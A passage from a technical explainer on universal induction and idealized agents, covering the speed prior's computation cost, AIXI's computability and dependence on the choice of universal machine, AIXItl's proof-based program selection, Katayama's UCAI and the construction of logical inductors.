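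S_Kt takes much longer to compute. Many long programs may finish quickly, and after k phases they could still add up to about 2/k to the total. S_Kt(x) could be as low as about 2⁻²⁰ for the same string, so the method needs more than a million phases, each at least twice as long as the one before. The computation time grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

These figures are upper limits, and a different method might be faster. No method could compute either prior in polynomial time, because the diagonal argument would then give a polynomial-time sequence that breaks the error bounds above. Filan and colleagues leave open the large gap between polynomial time and these upper limits.

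Both priors take less time to compute on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. S_Fast then takes only polynomial time, and S_Kt takes exponential time. The initial stretches of such a sequence have a fairly high prior probability, so FAST finds most of that probability in early phases. A predictor must also evaluate the wrong next symbol. That continuation isn't very improbable either, because a slightly longer program can run the original one for n symbols and then print the opposite symbol.

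S_Kt predicts random sources well, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently, even on the easy sequences. S_Fast predicts those sequences and can be computed efficiently on them, but it has no known guarantee for random sources.

Fixing limits in advance gives a predictor that needs less computation. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time and predicts every source that stays within chosen limits on polynomial time and information. It may fail on sources that need a higher power of n, whereas S_Kt doesn't require choosing limits in advance. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) takes a cruder approach. It calls running every program for every amount of time "somewhat impractical" and restricts the speed prior to programs of a fixed length, so a string that no program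 of that length prints gets probability zero.

### The objection from slow physical laws

Schmidhuber also treats the speed prior as a hypothesis about the universe. If a process like FAST generates our universe, he argues, then the probability that it will last 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ. He also predicts that the apparently random timing of radioactive beta decay comes from a short, fast program that nobody has discovered, and that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well" because it would require too much computation in parallel. He concedes that the prediction about randomness may be impossible to refute within any set period, since failing to find the program doesn't show that none exists.

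A commenter on *Efficient Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the speed prior "flat-out falsified by the observed extreme computational cost of physics". Quantum mechanics is the obvious example. The most direct way to simulate 300 two-state particles on an ordinary computer is to track 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists don't consider quantum mechanics less likely to be true because of this.

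The penalty depends on the size of the system. Both priors divide by the running time, so a factor of 2³⁰⁰ penalizes the theory by about 300 bits, as much as 300 extra bits of program would under S_Kt. If the computation per observation stays the same, this penalty applies only once, and a few thousand good predictions could make up for it. But a gram of water has more than 10²² molecules, and the direct method would incur a penalty of at least that many bits. No feasible record of observations would be long enough to overcome it.

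*Efficient Induction* suggests the reply that nobody can generate predictions from a hypothesis that is too slow to run, so nothing is lost by discarding it. The post treats this reply as unsatisfactory. Taken literally, the reply supports discarding every hypothesis that is too slow, but gives no reason to gradually discount the rest. Because a hypothesis's running time depends on the size of the universe it describes, this cutoff amounts to capping the size of the universe. The post favors measuring efficiency with quantum circuits, so that quantum laws would require little computation. This answers the objection, but builds a discovery about physics into the prior.

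The objection is weaker if S_Kt is used only for prediction. The inequality behind its loss bound holds on every string, whether or not μ is the true source. So if the true laws are slow to compute but some polynomial-time approximation to them predicts well, S_Kt's total log loss exceeds the approximation's by only O(log n) bits. A chemist who already works with approximations would lose little by this measure. The objection still applies to anyone who reads the prior's weights as the probabilities that particular laws are true, because a speed prior can give a correct theory negligible weight merely for taking too long to simulate.

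## AIXI

The Solomonoff prior and speed priors only predict a sequence, and their predictions don't affect it. AIXI also acts, so its observations depend partly on its actions.

In each cycle t, the agent takes an action and its environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history consists of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy assigns an action to every possible history. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. If the interaction never ends, a discount function γ(t) gives later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite.

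An environment ν assigns probabilities to sequences of percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses the mixture

ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ actions), with w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)),

over all lower semicomputable environments whose percepts don't depend on later actions. Like M, ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, because some environments stop producing percepts.

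The value of taking action a after history h is the expected reward in this cycle plus the value of the history that results:

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · (γ(t) · r + V(hae)), summed over all percepts e,

V(h) = the largest Q(h, a) over all actions a,

where r is the reward in e. AIXI takes an action with the largest Q. Expanding V(hae) in the same way produces another maximum and another sum, so the calculation alternates between averaging over percepts, which the agent can't control, and maximizing over actions, which it can.

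### A worked example

Suppose there are only two actions and two possible environments. Action α gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Action β gives a reward of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The second environment's program is one bit longer, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. We ignore discounting.

With one cycle left, α has an expected reward of 0.5 and β has 1/3, so the agent takes α. With two cycles left, taking α twice gives a total reward of 1. If the agent starts with β, it gets a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. In that case, it knows it is in the second environment and takes β again, for a total of 2. Otherwise it gets 0, switches to α, and ends with 0.5. The expected total is 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 0.5 = 1, the same as for taking α twice.

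| Cycles left | α first | β first | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | α |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 | β |

AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It tries β when there is enough time left for the information to pay for itself.

### Ties between actions

The real mixture contains infinitely many environments, and a program can only approximate their probabilities. Because rewards are never negative, the value of an action is still limit-computable, for the same reason that M's predictions are.

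Choosing an action also requires comparing the values. With one cycle left in the example, the values differ by about 0.17, so once both estimates are within 0.08 of their limits, α's estimate stays higher. With two cycles left, both values are exactly 1, and estimates such as 0.9993 and 0.9991 might keep changing order forever. No finite computation can confirm the tie, because the next program to print something could break it. The two actions are equally good, but a program that always picks the one with the higher current estimate may never settle on either.

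Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, prove that ties between actions can make a policy harder to compute than the action values it is based on. In one instance of their construction, action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Action α does the same in world i only if a certain program eventually prints its i-th symbol, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in. The two actions are equally good exactly when the program prints forever. If the agent prefers α in ties, its choice therefore shows whether the program prints forever, which no ordinary machine can determine in general, even in the limit.

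Allowing a small loss removes this difficulty. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible. A program can keep its current choice and switch only when another action looks better by some margin. Once the estimates have almost settled, each switch improves the true value by at least a fixed amount, so the program can switch only finitely many times. Using smaller margins in later cycles keeps the total loss below ε. Leike and Hutter prove that an ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable, and that ε may shrink to zero over time at any computable rate. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), their proof needs only limit-computable values, so showing that some values are lower semicomputable wouldn't directly improve the result.

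Even so, an agent that acts before the program's choice has settled can't take the action back.

### Environments that may end

The formula for Q counts every reward the agent receives. Hutter's 2005 definition for an infinite horizon leaves out all rewards from histories that end early. It computes the expected total reward up to cycle m, counting only histories that last that long, and then lets m go to infinity.

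Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition, α has value 0 and β has value 0.01, so the agent takes β. In effect, this definition conditions on the environment continuing forever. Leike and Hutter call the original definition the natural extension of game-tree search to games of chance, and trace the problem to the use of semimeasures, which allow the environment to end. They take no position on whether an agent should expect its environment to end. They prefer the recursive definition given above because it maximizes expected reward and is easier to compute. Whether an environment continues forever is the same kind of question that makes the measure mixture not limit computable.

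### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound shows that a policy is no harder to compute than problems at a given level, and a lower bound shows that it is at least as hard as certain problems. A policy is Π⁰₂-hard if we could answer any Π⁰₂ question by translating it into a history and checking which action the policy takes after that history. Σ⁰₁-hard means the same for Σ⁰₁ questions, such as whether a program halts. Δ⁰₄ is the level above Δ⁰₃. Leike and Hutter prove the following bounds for discounted AIXI with an infinite horizon.

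| Version of AIXI | Upper bound | Lower bound (for certain universal machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, exact | Δ⁰₄ | Π⁰₂-hard |
| Original definition, ε-optimal | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard |
| Recursive definition, exact | Δ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Recursive definition, ε-optimal | Δ⁰₂ (limit-computable) | Σ⁰₁-hard |

No Π⁰₂-hard policy is limit-computable, so AIXI as first defined is not limit-computable on the machines in question, even with a small loss allowed. A Σ⁰₁-hard policy can be limit-computable, as the halting problem is. The paper's theorems therefore leave open whether the exact recursive version is limit-computable, although its abstract says without qualification that AIXI isn't. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write more cautiously in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that exact AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ⁰₃. If there were only finitely many exact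 ties, a program could store the right action for each, and exact recursive AIXI would be limit-computable. Leike and Hutter list the number of ties as an open question for the original definition.

These levels are the same as in their 2015 conference paper. The later version makes the recursive definition the default and swaps the symbols for the two kinds of value, which can confuse anyone comparing the papers. It also corrects a definition and a proof, and now claims matching lower bounds only "in most cases".

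The proof that even ε-optimal AIXI can be Σ⁰₁-hard uses a universal machine that puts a large weight on one special environment. After a signal that encodes a program, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment eventually ends. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the best must take β exactly when the program halts.

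The only result Leike and Hutter prove for every universal machine is that AIXI isn't computable. If it were, a program could simulate it and generate an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy, and reward 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so its expected reward would approach 0. But this environment has a fixed positive weight in the mixture, so deviating would have an expected value of at least that weight. AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. This proof is the agent counterpart of Putnam's diagonal argument.

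### Optimality and the choice of universal machine

By definition, no policy has a higher expected reward under ξ than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as maximizing reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. The Legg-Hutter score uses the same average to measure intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

The weights AIXI assigns to environments depend on the choice of universal machine. For Solomonoff induction, a bad choice increases total log loss by at most the length, in bits, of a program that makes the chosen machine simulate a better one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no comparable bound.

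Their main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, there is an environment, "hell", that behaves just like ξ while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever once it deviates. The dogmatic prior weights hell and the ordinary mixture ξ in the ratio 1 to 0.01. Both make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so the ratio stays the same. Deviating therefore has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01 (with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1). AIXI will stick to π as long as π has an expected value above 0.01 under ξ.

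For instance, an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake could get stuck on a policy that is right only one time in three, even though random guessing would be right half the time. The machine behind this prior needs only 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. A predictor that used such a machine would lose at most 7 bits in total, because it sees the next symbol regardless of its forecast and can use it to rule out false hypotheses. AIXI, however, never takes the action that would test the threat of hell, so it can go on earning less reward forever.

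If AIXI has a finite lifetime of m cycles, a universal machine can make it indifferent between all policies. When there are two possible actions, this machine reads m random bits and uses them to determine in which cycles to swap the actions. The percepts then have the same probabilities whatever the agent does.

Other claims that AIXI is optimal are no stronger. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine's Legg-Hutter scale, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Every policy, including AIXI, is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because, for any two policies that act differently at some point, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 from then on to an agent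 that acts like the first policy at that point, and 0 from then on to an agent that doesn't.

No agent can do well in every environment. If one action leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, an agent that doesn't know which is which has to guess, and it can't recover from a mistake. Hutter acknowledges in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent can eventually perform as well in every environment as one that already knows it.

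A weaker standard, weak asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent's value approach the best value still available from its current position, on average over time. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI doesn't meet this standard in some computable environments, because the agent stops exploring too early. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it by adding periods of exploration whenever the agent expects to learn enough, and Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as another remedy. An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again.

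Extra exploration can be harmful. BayesExp must try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous, and an agent that has entered an inescapable trap can still count as weakly asymptotically optimal, since nothing better is available there. Leike gives an example in which Thompson sampling does much worse than AIXI's approach of maximizing expected reward. One of 1,001 levers is known to give a reward of 0.99. One of the others gives 1, but the agent doesn't know which, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that maximizes expected reward stays with the known lever and gets 10 less than the best possible total. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and gets about 500 less.

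One reply to the results on bad priors is that nobody would choose such strange machines. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translators to and from a reference machine leaves open which reference machine is natural. It also wouldn't exclude a dogmatic prior for a simple policy, because the machine that produces that prior is easy to describe. Another reply, which Hutter had already considered, is to regard AIXI as optimal by construction. Theorems that compare it with an agent that knows the environment would then measure how much harder it is to act without that knowledge.

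This second reply is coherent, but it gives up universality. AIXI is the best policy according to its own prior, and someone with a different prior has no reason to agree. In his thesis, Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", and the theorems support this. For every universal prior, AIXI learns to predict correctly the rewards of the policy it follows, but this doesn't tell it what rewards other policies would have earned. Stronger guarantees require restrictions. For example, an agent that looks only one cycle ahead succeeds at predicting sequences, because no threat about the future can influence it.

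### AIXI outside its own class of environments

ξ covers only lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI isn't computable. If a second AIXI is part of the environment, its choices are a fixed function of the history that no program can compute, so no environment in the mixture describes it exactly. Wyeth and Hutter call this an unrealizable situation, meaning that a process outside the agent's hypotheses generates the data.

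When two AIXIs play each other repeatedly, each gives zero weight to the other's true policy. They might still learn to predict each other if the play follows a simple pattern, but the convergence theorems don't apply because they assume that the true environment is in the mixture. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the general task the grain of truth problem, which is to find a reasonable prior that gives players positive probability of each other's actual behaviour. Reflective oracles, developed after AIXI, solve it by enlarging the class of environments.

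The same gap affects AIXI's view of itself. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can change its policy, so it can't consider that a falling rock might damage the computer it runs on and change how it chooses actions.

An obvious fix is to let the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, using a single Solomonoff-style prior over the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter examine this variant in an environment that returns each action bit as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the prior never comes to reliably assign high probability to the next reward equaling the action just taken. Normalizing the prior fixes this in every deterministic environment, but whether it also works in random ones is an open problem. The sequences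 that cause the failure are all uncomputable, so a computable agent could not produce one in this environment. However, this agent may not be computable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether its choices would ever produce such a sequence.

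## AIXItl

An agent that must act by a deadline can't wait for AIXI's values to settle. Hutter published a computable alternative, AIXItl, along with AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The t and l stand for limits on running time and program length.

AIXItl limits the programs that choose actions to a length of at most l bits and a running time of t. Its hypotheses about the environment are the same as AIXI's. Hutter considered cutting off the hypotheses but rejected the idea. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes the limits as applying to environment models, which is a common mistake.

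### Why Hutter didn't cut off the hypotheses

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes and rejects an agent that keeps only the environments that a program of at most l bits can compute within t steps, and then plans as AIXI does. It is computable, but it has to consider every sequence of actions and percepts up to its planning horizon. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 20 cycles, there are 4²⁰ sequences, about a trillion, and the agent has to evaluate up to 2^l environments on them.

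Hutter's main objection is that the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as a brute-force planner that knows the environment and has a normal amount of time. In chess, such a planner searches every line of play and plays very poorly at any reasonable speed. Good chess programs rely on shortcuts that brute-force planning leaves out. Hutter therefore searches over complete strategies, which may contain any shortcut that fits within the limits.

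### Ratings and why they need proofs

Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action together with a rating, which is a number that estimates how much reward the program would collect if it chose every action from then on. The quantity it estimates is

V(p, h) = Σ 2^(−|q|) · R(p, q, h), summed over the environment programs q that fit the history h,

where R(p, q, h) is the total reward that p would get from q between now and the horizon. This is AIXI's expected reward, except that Hutter doesn't divide by the combined weight of the environments that fit. The division would scale every program's value by the same factor, so leaving it out doesn't affect which program is best. It also makes V lower semicomputable, because rewards are never negative and running the environments for longer can only add to the total.

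No program can compute V exactly, so AIXItl can't check a rating by comparing it with the true value. If it simply trusted the ratings, a useless program could win by always printing a huge number. Hutter therefore calls a program a valid approximation, written VA(p), if

p's rating after h ≤ V(p, h) for every cycle and every history h.

AIXItl uses only programs for which it has found a proof of VA(p). In the following example, the numbers are invented.

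| Program | True value | Rating | Short enough proof of validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 10 | No, because the rating is too high |
| D | 8 | 8 | No, although the rating is correct |

Without the proof requirement, AIXItl would follow C, the worst of the four. With it, AIXItl follows B.

Although V is incomputable, it is possible to prove a lower bound on it because V can be approximated from below. Hutter's example is a program that approximates AIXI's best achievable value for a fixed number of steps, then outputs the bound it has reached as its rating, along with the matching action. With more steps, such ratings come arbitrarily close to the best value. A program can also check its own rating in each cycle and output 0 whenever the check fails. The proof then only has to confirm that the program does this.

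### The algorithm

AIXItl has a third limit, l_P, on the length of proofs. It works as follows:

1. Go through every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in a chosen formal system, that some program is valid. Keep the programs that have such proofs.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for at most t steps. If a program hasn't finished by then, set its rating to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
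4. Find the program with the highest rating and perform its action.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

The proof search happens only once. After that, all the remaining programs run in every cycle and keep their working memory from one cycle to the next. They also receive the actions AIXItl took, which may differ from the ones they proposed. A program with a low rating in one cycle may have the highest rating in a later one.

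### The optimality theorem

In the theorem's ordering, program p is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if p's rating is at least as high as p′'s in every cycle and after every history. AIXItl's rating is that of the program it selects.

Hutter's theorem states that AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than any program p that meets three conditions:

- p is at most l bits long;
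- p takes at most t steps per cycle;
- a proof of VA(p) of length at most l_P exists.

This follows almost immediately from the algorithm. Any such p passes the proof search and finishes on time, and AIXItl always selects the program with the highest rating. The paper's abstract leaves out the proof condition and calls AIXItl effectively more intelligent than any other agent within the limits on time and length.

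A higher rating doesn't guarantee more reward, partly because AIXItl can switch programs mid-plan. Suppose program A has a rating of 8 in the first cycle because its plan leads to a reward in the fifth. In the second cycle, A can't establish a bound in time and outputs 0, so AIXItl switches to program B, which has a rating of 1. If B's action ruins the plan, AIXItl may receive a reward of only 1, although following A throughout would have earned at least 8. The theorem still holds because AIXItl had the highest rating in both cycles.

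Hutter recognizes that a program must be able to continue what another program began. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game midway, which is usually difficult, whereas changing players between games is easy. He expects few problems in environments that divide into independent episodes.

The time limit creates another gap because a proof of validity applies to the program as written, but AIXItl substitutes an arbitrary action when the program runs out of time. An earlier rating valid for the original program may therefore be too high for the interrupted one.

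### What it costs

Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For l = 100 and t = 10⁶, this is

2¹⁰⁰ · 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps.

A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 billion years for one cycle, roughly three times the age of the universe. A length of 100 bits encodes only about twelve characters of ordinary text. For programs of a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits, the factor 2^l is about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

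The proof search takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, since there are 2^(l_P) strings and checking each takes about l_P² steps. A proof has to specify the program it is about, so l_P is normally much larger than l. With l_P = 1,000, the set-up takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps, the same number as 10²⁷¹ cycles of the agent above. The time per cycle is therefore a poor guide to how long the first action would take.

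Hutter says a direct implementation of AIXItl is possible for toy environments at best. A related algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* searches for proofs that a faster program computes the same function as a given one, and runs the program with the best proved time bound. Hutter suggests this approach could avoid the factor 2^l, but would require an even larger fixed amount of computation.

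### What the proof requirement leaves out

In the earlier table, AIXItl ignores D because no short enough proof exists, even though D is good and its rating is correct. Raising l_P helps if a longer proof exists, but some true statements have no proof in the chosen system.

Leike constructs a universal machine that takes advantage of this. The machine runs an extra program, q, alongside every program. q lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If q halts, the machine outputs a rating of 2, which is too high because no true value exceeds 1. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts and all programs behave as they did before, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove that q never halts. A proof that any program is valid would also prove this, so no such proof exists, and AIXItl has no programs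 to choose from, however high its limits. A stronger formal system could prove that q never halts, but the same construction can be repeated for that system.

A valid program can also give itself a rating below its true value, as A does in the table. A program that always outputs a rating of 0 is valid, but the rating can't show that the program is good. Hutter concedes that a program might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonable amount of time to justify them. He doubts that finding good actions can be completely separate from justifying them in complex programs, though he accepts that the justification may not translate into a bound on V.

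Even a perfect rating would measure only expected reward under AIXI's prior, so AIXItl has the same problem with bad universal machines as AIXI. Under the dogmatic prior described earlier, a program that departs from the favored policy has a value below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any valid rating of that program must also be below 0.01, even if the program would do well in the real environment.

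Hutter expects AIXItl's behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow, but he doesn't prove it, and Leike's machine is a counterexample to the general claim. Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and prefers to run the limit-computable approximation of ε-optimal AIXI with a fixed budget. That agent is also computable, and it converges as the budget grows, which is a strong argument for it if the aim is to approximate AIXI. AIXItl's theorem instead provides a comparison, at fixed limits, with every program that has a short enough proof, including programs that use shortcuts.

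### UCAI

In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2019) makes AIXI computable by changing the language of its hypotheses. The agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), uses a language such as a typed lambda calculus, in which every program is certain to finish computing each percept. This replaces the timeout and the limit on the length of environment programs. UCAI keeps AIXI's preference for short programs and its method of planning.

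Removing programs that run forever solves the problem that made M's predictions incomputable. If all programs longer than 20 bits have a combined weight of one in a million, UCAI can run each of the other programs until it produces its output, which takes a finite time, and then compute each probability to within a millionth. Katayama proves that UCAI's action values are computable to any precision.

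Exact ties between actions' values remain a problem for UCAI, as they are for AIXI. Katayama avoids them by altering each program's prior weight by a tiny random amount. For any action, some environment gives the highest reward from then on if the agent takes that action and the lowest if it doesn't. The random part of that environment's weight therefore affects the actions' values differently, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. With an ideal source of random bits, UCAI can choose its action in finite time with probability 1.

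The theorem puts no bound on that time. Two values may agree for many digits, and a program that is certain to finish may still take impractically long. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* objects that a realistic environment would require long programs, and the number of programs grows exponentially with their length.

Katayama argues that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl because its language can simulate a Turing machine with any timeout and its programs can be of any length. These are good reasons to say UCAI considers more environments than the cut-off agent Hutter rejected. But Katayama, too, treats l and t as limits on AIXItl's environment programs. AIXItl actually rates strategies against AIXI's full mixture, which includes environments that UCAI leaves out. For example, a computable environment can run the nth program in UCAI's list in cycle n and return a different percept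 from the program's. No program on the list describes this environment, by the diagonal argument Putnam used against computable predictors.

Katayama replies that the real world can simulate a Turing machine over many interactions without completing an unlimited computation in any one of them. This is a reasonable defense of UCAI's hypotheses, but it doesn't show that UCAI would earn more reward than AIXItl. Katayama also argues that UCAI would do better under a deadline, because it can skip long programs once the short ones have settled which action is best. No theorem supports this comparison, and UCAI still plans by brute force, which was Hutter's reason for rejecting the cut-off agent.

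## Logical inductors

A logical inductor, as Garrabrant and colleagues define it, must assign probabilities to mathematical statements while a theorem prover is still working on them, whereas AIXItl requires a proof about a program before using it.

### The criterion

The statements are sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. On day n the reasoner publishes a number Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. This number is both its probability for φ and the price in dollars at which it must buy or sell shares in φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A program must be able to compute the whole sequence of prices.

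A deductive process supplies the proved sentences. By day n it has listed a finite number of them, and it never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The bettors are called traders. On day n, each trader writes a strategy, a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into buy and sell orders. The time taken to write it may grow only polynomially with n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

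A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so the definition needs a way to value those shares. Garrabrant and colleagues use "worlds", which are assignments of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns true to every sentence proved so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds contradict arithmetic in ways that the deductive process hasn't yet revealed.

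A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of φ is 0.3 and the price of its negation, ¬φ, is 0.4. A trader can buy one share of each for 70 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 30 cents without knowing which one is true. If the prices never change and the trader buys a pair every day, it gains 0.3n dollars in n days and exploits the prices. If the reasoner corrects the prices after 100 days, it has lost $30. The criterion allows this loss because it allows any mistakes confined to finitely many days.

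A trader can take a temporary risk while exploiting a market. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 21, then on day 20 there are still plausible worlds in which the trader is down $10. From day 21 on, each of its shares is worth $1 in every plausible world, and it gains 50 cents a day.

The logical induction criterion relaxes a condition used in an older argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities shouldn't allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. The logical induction criterion considers only betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce, and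 it forbids only unlimited losses.

### Why each day's computation halts

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm combines all the polynomial-time traders into a single "trading firm" and then searches for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. There are infinitely many traders and infinitely many possible prices, so it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever finishes computing a day's prices.

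The algorithm lists the traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it counts as making no trade. The list includes every polynomial-time trader. Only the first n traders are active on day n.

One trader's losses could ruin the firm, so the algorithm gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could take the trader's losses beyond that budget in a plausible world. The algorithm cannot determine what budget a successful trader will need, so the firm includes a copy of each trader for every budget of 1, 2, 3, ... dollars. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b).

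This is an infinite sum, but the algorithm can calculate a number C larger than the total any active trader could have lost so far. A budget above C changes nothing, so all copies with such budgets place the same order. Their weights add up to 2^(−k−C), and one term can replace them all, which leaves a finite sum.

The algorithm must now find prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it can't make a profit.

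The fixed point may involve irrational prices, which the algorithm can't write down, but by continuity the firm's gain is still below 2⁻ⁿ at rational prices close enough to it. The algorithm tries combinations of rational prices one after another and stops at the first that keeps the gain below 2⁻ⁿ. Each check is finite because the firm trades in finitely many sentences, and only their truth values affect its gain. All other sentences get a price of 0 that day.

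For example, suppose the firm consists of one trader that buys 1 − P(φ) − P(¬φ) shares of φ and the same number of ¬φ. At prices of 0.3 and 0.4, it buys 0.3 shares of each for 21 cents and gains 9 cents whichever sentence is true. On day 5 the limit is 2⁻⁵ dollars, or about 3 cents, so the algorithm rejects these prices. At 0.49 and 0.49, the trader buys only 0.02 shares of each. The algorithm also checks worlds where both sentences are true, but even there the trader would gain only about 2 cents, so the algorithm accepts these prices.

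If traders could react discontinuously, the search might never end. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys a share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price makes a large profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must trade nothing at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose a price near that one.

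The firm's gains over all days add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1. If some trader exploited the prices, one of its budgeted copies would too. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that copy, and its losses on all the others can't exceed $2, so the firm would also gain without limit. Since its gains stay below $1, no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices.

### Daily beliefs and limiting beliefs

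Each day's beliefs are computable, because the algorithm outputs every price as an exact fraction and halts. The price of every sentence φ also converges to a limiting belief, P∞(φ). If the price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying at the low price and selling at the high one, gaining more than 20 cents each time.

Similar trades force the limiting beliefs, P∞, to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. P∞ gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence whose negation is a theorem. If the axioms imply that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities.

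P∞ is limit-computable, since a program can output P₁(φ), P₂(φ) and so on, but it isn't computable. If a program could calculate P∞(φ) to within 1/4, its estimate would be at least 3/4 for every provable sentence and at most 1/4 for every refutable one. This would give a program S that always halts and outputs yes for provable sentences, no for refutable ones, and either yes or no for the rest.

A diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem shows that no program S can answer yes or no to every sentence of arithmetic, with yes for each sentence Peano arithmetic proves and no for each one it refutes. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program q and runs S on the sentence "q outputs 0 when given its own text". D outputs 1 if S answers yes and 0 if S answers no. When D is given its own text, it runs S on the sentence "D outputs 0 when given its own text". Whatever D then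 outputs can be proved in Peano arithmetic by tracing D's steps. If S answers yes, D outputs 1, so the sentence is refutable and S should have answered no. If S answers no, D outputs 0, so the sentence is provable and S should have answered yes.

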